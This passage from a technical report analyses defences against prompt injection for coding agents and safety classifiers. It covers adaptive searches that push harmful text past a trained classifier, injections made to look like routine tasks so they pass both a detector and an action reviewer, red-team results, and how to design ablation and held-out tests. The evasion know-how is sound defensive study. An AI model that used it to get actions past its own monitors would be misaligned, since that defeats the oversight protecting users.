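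The method may not work as well on other classifiers. On the small Llama Guard 3, it cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the model then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts containing a harmless imitation of the attack, up from 2.4%. Kanwat could not explain the increase. On Shieldstral, the false-positive rate on such texts rose only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

### Two methods without training

An operator who cannot retrain a classifier can put a program in front of it. Kanwat compared two such programs, both of which use a fixed list of English patterns to find label-like text. A structure detector flags any text that matches the list and sends the rest to the classifier. Separate scoring splits the text at each match, runs the classifier on every segment and on the whole text, and keeps the highest score. This score is the training target described above, computed as each input arrives, and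 it requires one extra classifier run per segment.

| | Bypass rate | Harmless structured texts flagged | Harmless texts with a harmless imitation of the attack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Reserved tokens only | 76.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Structure detector | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| Separate scoring | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Training | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
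| Training and reserved tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Both programs stopped every attack of the kinds used in training. Nearly all the attacks that got through used labels in languages other than English, which the list did not cover. A longer list would have caught them, so the 23% mainly measures how well the list's author anticipated this test.

The two methods differ more clearly in their false positives. The structure detector flagged more than half of the harmless structured texts, so it would be unusable on a forum where people post forms, chat logs or code. Separate scoring flagged about one in ten, partly because each extra segment is another chance for a false alarm. Separate scoring seems a reasonable stopgap for an operator who relies on somebody else's classifier and can accommodate the extra runs.

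### Adaptive search and the limits of fixed tests

In a final test, Kanwat attacked the trained classifier with a program that could read its score. The program tried up to 300 variations on each of 50 harmful texts and kept changing the lowest-scoring ones. It got 47 of the 50 texts past the trained classifier and 34 past the version with reserved tokens. This 13-text difference is the study's only evidence that the tokens help, and it comes from one training run of each version.

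| Attack on the trained classifier | Training | Training and reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, share of attempts that passed | 0.8–1.6% | 0.9% |
| 684 listed variations, texts with at least one success | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the score, texts with at least one success | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The number of attempts could explain part of the gap between the top and bottom rows, but not most of it. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of passing, 300 attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time, and 684 attempts would almost always succeed. In the middle row, however, 684 attempts succeeded for only 4 texts in 50. The guided search did much better with fewer attempts because it could go beyond the list.

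Every successful attack it found used harmless text from a collection of ordinary user requests. No attack in the training data or the fixed test had used text from that collection. Most of the successful attacks also used an arrangement that made up less than 2% of the training attacks and did not occur in the fixed test. The fixed test did contain formats and wording that were new to the classifier, but it still resembled the training data in ways that its designer had not thought to vary.

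In a control run, the program could add only harmless text and could not imitate the classifier's prompt. It still got 26 of the 50 texts past the trained classifier, and 35 past the original. About half of the remaining weakness therefore has little to do with marking. Enough well-chosen harmless text can lower the score of a harmful passage. A boundary around the whole post doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's additions are inside it.

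An attacker can use any attack in a fixed test or a different one, so a determined attacker could succeed at least as often as the best attack in the test. A bypass rate of 75% is therefore enough to reject a defence, but a rate of 1% shows only that the tested attacks rarely succeed.

Tests of the other marks in this section also show that good results against simple attacks can be misleading. With Qin and colleagues' prompt, which used tags and an answer cue, 10% of ordinary attacks on sentiment classification succeeded, but so did 90–100% of attacks optimised against the model and its probes. Gros and Gleave cite an earlier test in which only 1% of attacks succeeded when the text was wrapped as a tool result. That test used one model and a simple fixed attack, and its result could easily have persuaded an operator to adopt the layout that did worst in Gros and Gleave's own search.

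Kanwat's search had an advantage that an outside attacker may lack, since many services return only a verdict, without a score, and limit the number of attempts. Withholding the score is sensible, but it does little to protect a classifier whose weights are public, because an attacker can run the search on a private copy. Shieldstral's weights are public, and so are those of a retrained copy of Kanwat's defended version.

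## Combining the measures and testing them

In the upload example, the planted sentence does harm only if the injection detector misses it, the agent follows it, and the resulting command is exempt from review or gets the classifier's approval. The probability of all three is

P(harm) = P(missed) × P(followed | missed) × P(passed | missed and followed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". As with a two-stage classifier, each factor counts only the injections that survived the earlier steps. Multiplying the layers' error rates from separate tests gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, so that an injection that beats one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next.

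### One injection against three layers

Suppose attackers plant 1,000 injections that ask for an upload. The detector misses 30% of them, the agent follows 10% of those it reads without a warning, and the classifier approves 5.7% of the resulting uploads. The last figure is auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attempts at data theft, and the other two are invented. If the layers fail independently, each injection has a 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.057, or 0.17%, chance of causing harm, so about 1.7 of the 1,000 would succeed.

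Now suppose that 50 of the injections describe the upload as a routine part of the developer's task, such as sending a test log to a reporting service. The detector misses all 50 because they don't look like attacks, and the classifier would approve all 50 uploads because they look like something the developer wanted. The other 950 injections are cruder. If each layer's overall error rate stays the same, the detector misses 250 of these and the classifier would approve 7.

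| | Independent failures | Same text defeats detector and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Injections planted | 1,000 | 50 plausible, 950 crude |
| Missed by the detector | 300 | 50 plausible, 250 crude |
| Followed by the agent | 30 | 5 plausible, 25 crude |
| Approved by the classifier | 1.7 | 5 plausible, 0.2 crude |

Three times as many attacks succeed in the second case as in the first. Without a detector, 5.7 would succeed, so the detector prevents 4 in the first case and only about 0.5 in the second. An operator who tested each layer separately would measure identical error rates in both cases.

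Attackers also choose their text. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. The average success rate is only 0.5%, but if 10,000 agents read a page with one of the 50 plausible texts, about 1,000 would carry out the upload.

The calculation changes in auto mode because a flagged text still reaches the agent, with a warning, and because some actions are exempt from the classifier. If the warned agent follows 1% of the 700 flagged injections in the first case, it proposes 7 more uploads, of which the classifier approves an average of 0.4. If the attacker can do the damage with an exempt action, the last factor is 1, so all 30 injections that the unwarned agent follows succeed.

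### How far the layers fail independently

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic states that auto mode's two layers "fail independently", because the detector acts on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. The design helps, since the classifier never reads the injection, but a plausible request can still get past both layers, as in the second case above.

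Testing the claim would require results for the same attacks with only the detector on, only the classifier on, and both on. In its coding test, Anthropic switched only the detector (its injection probes) on and off. An automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The tool had already trained on the same scenarios with earlier models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success.

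| Model | Without probes | With probes | Reduction in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, without extended reasoning | 17.44% (38) | 4.11% (26) | 76% |
| Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 70% |
| Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) | 68% |
| Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning | 0.31% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 71% |
| Mythos 5, with extended reasoning | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) | 9% |

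The probes prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on most of the models, but hardly any on Mythos 5. Perhaps the probes also missed the few attacks that worked on Mythos 5, or the warning had little effect on that model. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since there were only about 35 successes in each condition. Whatever the reason, an operator cannot assume that a detector will be as useful with a new model as it was with the old one.

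A larger test of web browsing compared using both layers with using neither. Professional attackers had 10 attempts in each of 129 environments. Against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, 31.5% of attempts (roughly 406 of 1,290) succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode. Against Mythos 5, auto mode reduced the rate from 29.7% to zero. This is strong evidence that the two layers together stop attacks that would otherwise work. It doesn't show how much each layer contributed, or what would happen if the attackers tuned their text against auto mode itself.

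### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with Codex, in the versions available on July 17, 2026. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, which it did not show to Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft, fraud or stolen login details. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models tested.

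| | Without safeguards | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Codex Auto-review) |

The left column matters most for interpreting the zeros. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, so the test provides very little evidence of how well its detector or classifier works. Most of the gap between the two products comes from the underlying models.

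For Codex, successful attacks fell by 69%, from 137 to 42 out of 720. This is a better measurement of a safeguard than any the test provides for auto mode, but it combines the effects of the reviewer and the sandbox, since the mode without safeguards has neither.

The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own tools, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic says the results should be read as a measurement of the underlying model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may no longer hold.

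What the zeros can establish depends on how many independent trials there were. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. With 720 independent runs, the true success rate could be as high as 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same task and attack, and may all succeed or fail together. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the limit is 4.1%.

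The 720 runs are worth somewhere between 72 and 720 independent ones. If *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the number is about 720/(1 + 9*r*). A correlation of 0.5 gives 131 independent runs and a limit of 2.3%.

Anthropic's other tests suggest that the correlation is substantial. When Gray Swan's tool attacked Opus 5 through a computer's screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In a separate public benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The 42 successes against Codex could likewise have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios.

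Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that his own attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in up to 80% of attempts (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*).

### Apollo Research's attack-and-fix exercise

Apollo Research tested auto mode's classifier more directly, in a two-week project with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and suggested fixes. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received.

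The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, mentioned earlier, is for both sets combined. On the separate set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one caught. If that set also started at a miss rate of 12%, the new rate would be about 8%, so the fixes seem to have worked almost as well on unfamiliar attacks as on the ones Anthropic had studied.

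The exercise is therefore good evidence that the changes did more than patch particular examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic warns against reading it that way. The exercise also does not show how the new version would perform against someone who studied it for new weaknesses. Anthropic published no false-positive rate for the hardened classifier, so it is unclear whether some of the improvement came from blocking more of everything.

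### The study of paid testers

A classifier that misses 7% or 11% of dangerous actions may still be safer than the person it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier then judged the same commands.

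| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

People and auto mode reviewed the same commands, so the table also shows what would happen if a person and auto mode both had to approve each one. Together they would have let through 110 commands, only 6 fewer than auto mode alone. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be about 100, so the commands that auto mode missed were slightly harder for people too. But people catch so little that adding one as a second reviewer would help almost not at all, even if the failures were independent.

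The study is strong evidence that people who click through many prompts review them poorly, but weaker evidence about a developer protecting her own work, since the testers had no files of their own at stake. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. The study also did not measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked, and the dangerous commands did not come from attackers trying to fool it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still passed and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results.

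Data from real sessions are consistent with the controlled study. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are less reliable than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

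### The measures compared

The measures reduce different kinds of error, and several reduce one kind while increasing another. The figures in the table come from different systems and test sets, so they show the direction and rough size of each effect but can't be used to rank the measures.

| Measure | Misses | False positives | Cost | Remaining evasion route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption rule | Adds every dangerous item it exempts | Removes them for exempt items | Avoided 92.8% of reviews in the Codex snapshot | Doing the harm with exempt actions |
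| First-stage filter, followed by full review | Adds the filter's misses to those of the full review | 0.4% in auto mode, against 8.5% for the filter alone | About 14% of full review in the worked example | A wrong "safe" from the filter, after which nothing else runs |
| Injection detector | Prevented about 70% of successful attacks on most Claude models, 9% on one | From none to 30% of harmless AgentDojo tool results | One small model or probe per text | An instruction that looks like part of the user's task |
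| Source removal | Stops direct injection, but hides dangers visible only in the removed text | Rise when the classifier lacks a fact that would justify the action | Shortens the prompt | A routine-looking command, or a harmful script that appears only by name |
| Quoted-text masking | Stops injection from quotations, but hides abuse placed in them | Should fall for complaints, though nobody has measured it | Little for the mask, up to 1.7 times the tokens if the classifier compares two readings | Abuse inside quotation marks |
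| Marking | Prompt changes help some models; training cut one classifier's bypass rate from 75% to about 1% | Hardly changed on that classifier, rose sharply on another | About a hundred tokens, or a short training run | False claims in the marked text, or an adaptive search |

Some combinations work only in the right order. The detector should scan a text before masking or datamarking changes it. Masking can replace an injection with a placeholder, and the characters that datamarking inserts could hide phrases the detector would otherwise recognize. An exemption rule runs first by design, so the operator should check that no exempt action can change what the later layers do, for example by editing the classifier's rules.

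### Testing each layer by removing it

Ablation means switching off one part of a system and measuring what changes. A complete test of four layers covers 16 combinations. A shorter test runs the same attacks six times: with no layers, with all four, and with each one missing in turn. If removing the detector makes no difference, the other layers are probably catching the same attacks, and the operator can decide whether to keep the detector despite its false alarms.

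In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched nine security mechanisms on and off in six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. They planted misleading text and hostile files in 23 coding tasks and used the same model throughout. One program checked whether the agent finished the legitimate task, and another checked whether the attack took effect.

Cutting off the network reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it reduced the share of completed work by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.8% and completed work by 34 points. Letting agents skip approval prompts raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6% and helped them finish more tasks. An operator who measured only attack success or only completed work could choose any of these settings for the wrong reason. Zhu and colleagues also found that lists of permitted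 commands reduced attacks with only a small loss of completed work, but that an attack could sometimes reach a forbidden operation through a permitted command. The test plan should therefore include several ways of doing the same harm.

An operator should also keep the old version of each layer for comparison. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The attack succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Testing only the improved version would not have shown that the original safeguards lowered the rate by just 0.4 percentage points.

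It also helps to record every layer's verdict on every attack, including attacks that another layer has already stopped. The resulting table, like the one for the paid testers, lets an operator calculate the conditional probabilities directly. Ablation is still needed for a detector that issues warnings, because a warning works only by changing what the agent does next.

The test must deliver the attack in a realistic place. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every call when the researchers put the instruction to make the call in the user's message. The classifier presumably took this as the user's consent, as it should, so the result doesn't show how it handles injection. The researchers then moved the instruction to the system prompt, but could score only the calls that the agent made. Inserting actions into recorded sessions, as Apollo did, avoids both problems when the aim is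 to test the classifier alone.

### Held-out and adaptive attacks

Before tuning anything, the operator should set aside whole kinds of attack for the final test instead of a random sample. A random sample would contain near-copies of attacks that the developers have already studied. After each change, the operator should report how many attacks the system newly misses as well as how many it newly catches. Repeatedly using the held-out set to choose between versions amounts to tuning on it, so the operator should replace the set from time to time.

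Fixed attacks are useful for checking that an update has not broken anything, but Kanwat's guided search showed that they are a poor test of resistance to a determined attacker. The plan should therefore include people or programs that try to get a harmful result from the whole system, given information about which layers are present and whatever feedback a real attacker would get. Every version being compared should be tested with the same number of attempts. The operator should report the share of attempts that succeeded and, because an attacker needs only one success, the share of scenarios with at least one.

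The formula for zero successes also gives the required test size. To show with 95% confidence that attacks work in fewer than 1% of scenarios, an operator needs about 300 different scenarios with no successful attacks. Running 30 scenarios ten times each would not be enough if runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Testing with attacks alone cannot show whether a system blocks too much harmless text. Random samples of ordinary traffic give the false-positive rate that users will experience, but they contain few difficult cases. The operator therefore also needs a set of harmless texts that contain quotations or instructions, and should report the results for that set separately.

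| Harmless case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| An installation guide tells the reader to run three commands, and the user asked for the installation | No detector flag, and the commands run |
| A forum complaint quotes an abusive message | The complaint appears |
| The same complaint quotes an abusive message that contains an injection | The detector flags the injection, and the complaint still appears |
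| A developer asks for a summary of notes about a past injection attack | The agent summarises the notes and follows no instruction in them |
| A password service asks the user to enter a code to confirm a change the user requested | The agent can finish the change |

Each dangerous case should also have a similar but safe counterpart, as in *Shall We Approve?*. For the forum, one pair could be the complaint and a post that endorses the quotation in it. For the agent, a pair could be two uploads with the same command and file name, where one file is a test log and the other contains passwords.

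Test sets often contain too few harmless samples to establish a low false-positive rate. *CodeIPI*, an open test for coding agents, pairs 35 injected samples with 10 harmless ones and reports no false positives. But by the same formula, no errors in 10 independent cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases without an error, which an operator can easily collect from recorded traffic. *CodeIPI* is still a safe starting point for an operator's own tests, because it plants fake secrets in a container with no network access.
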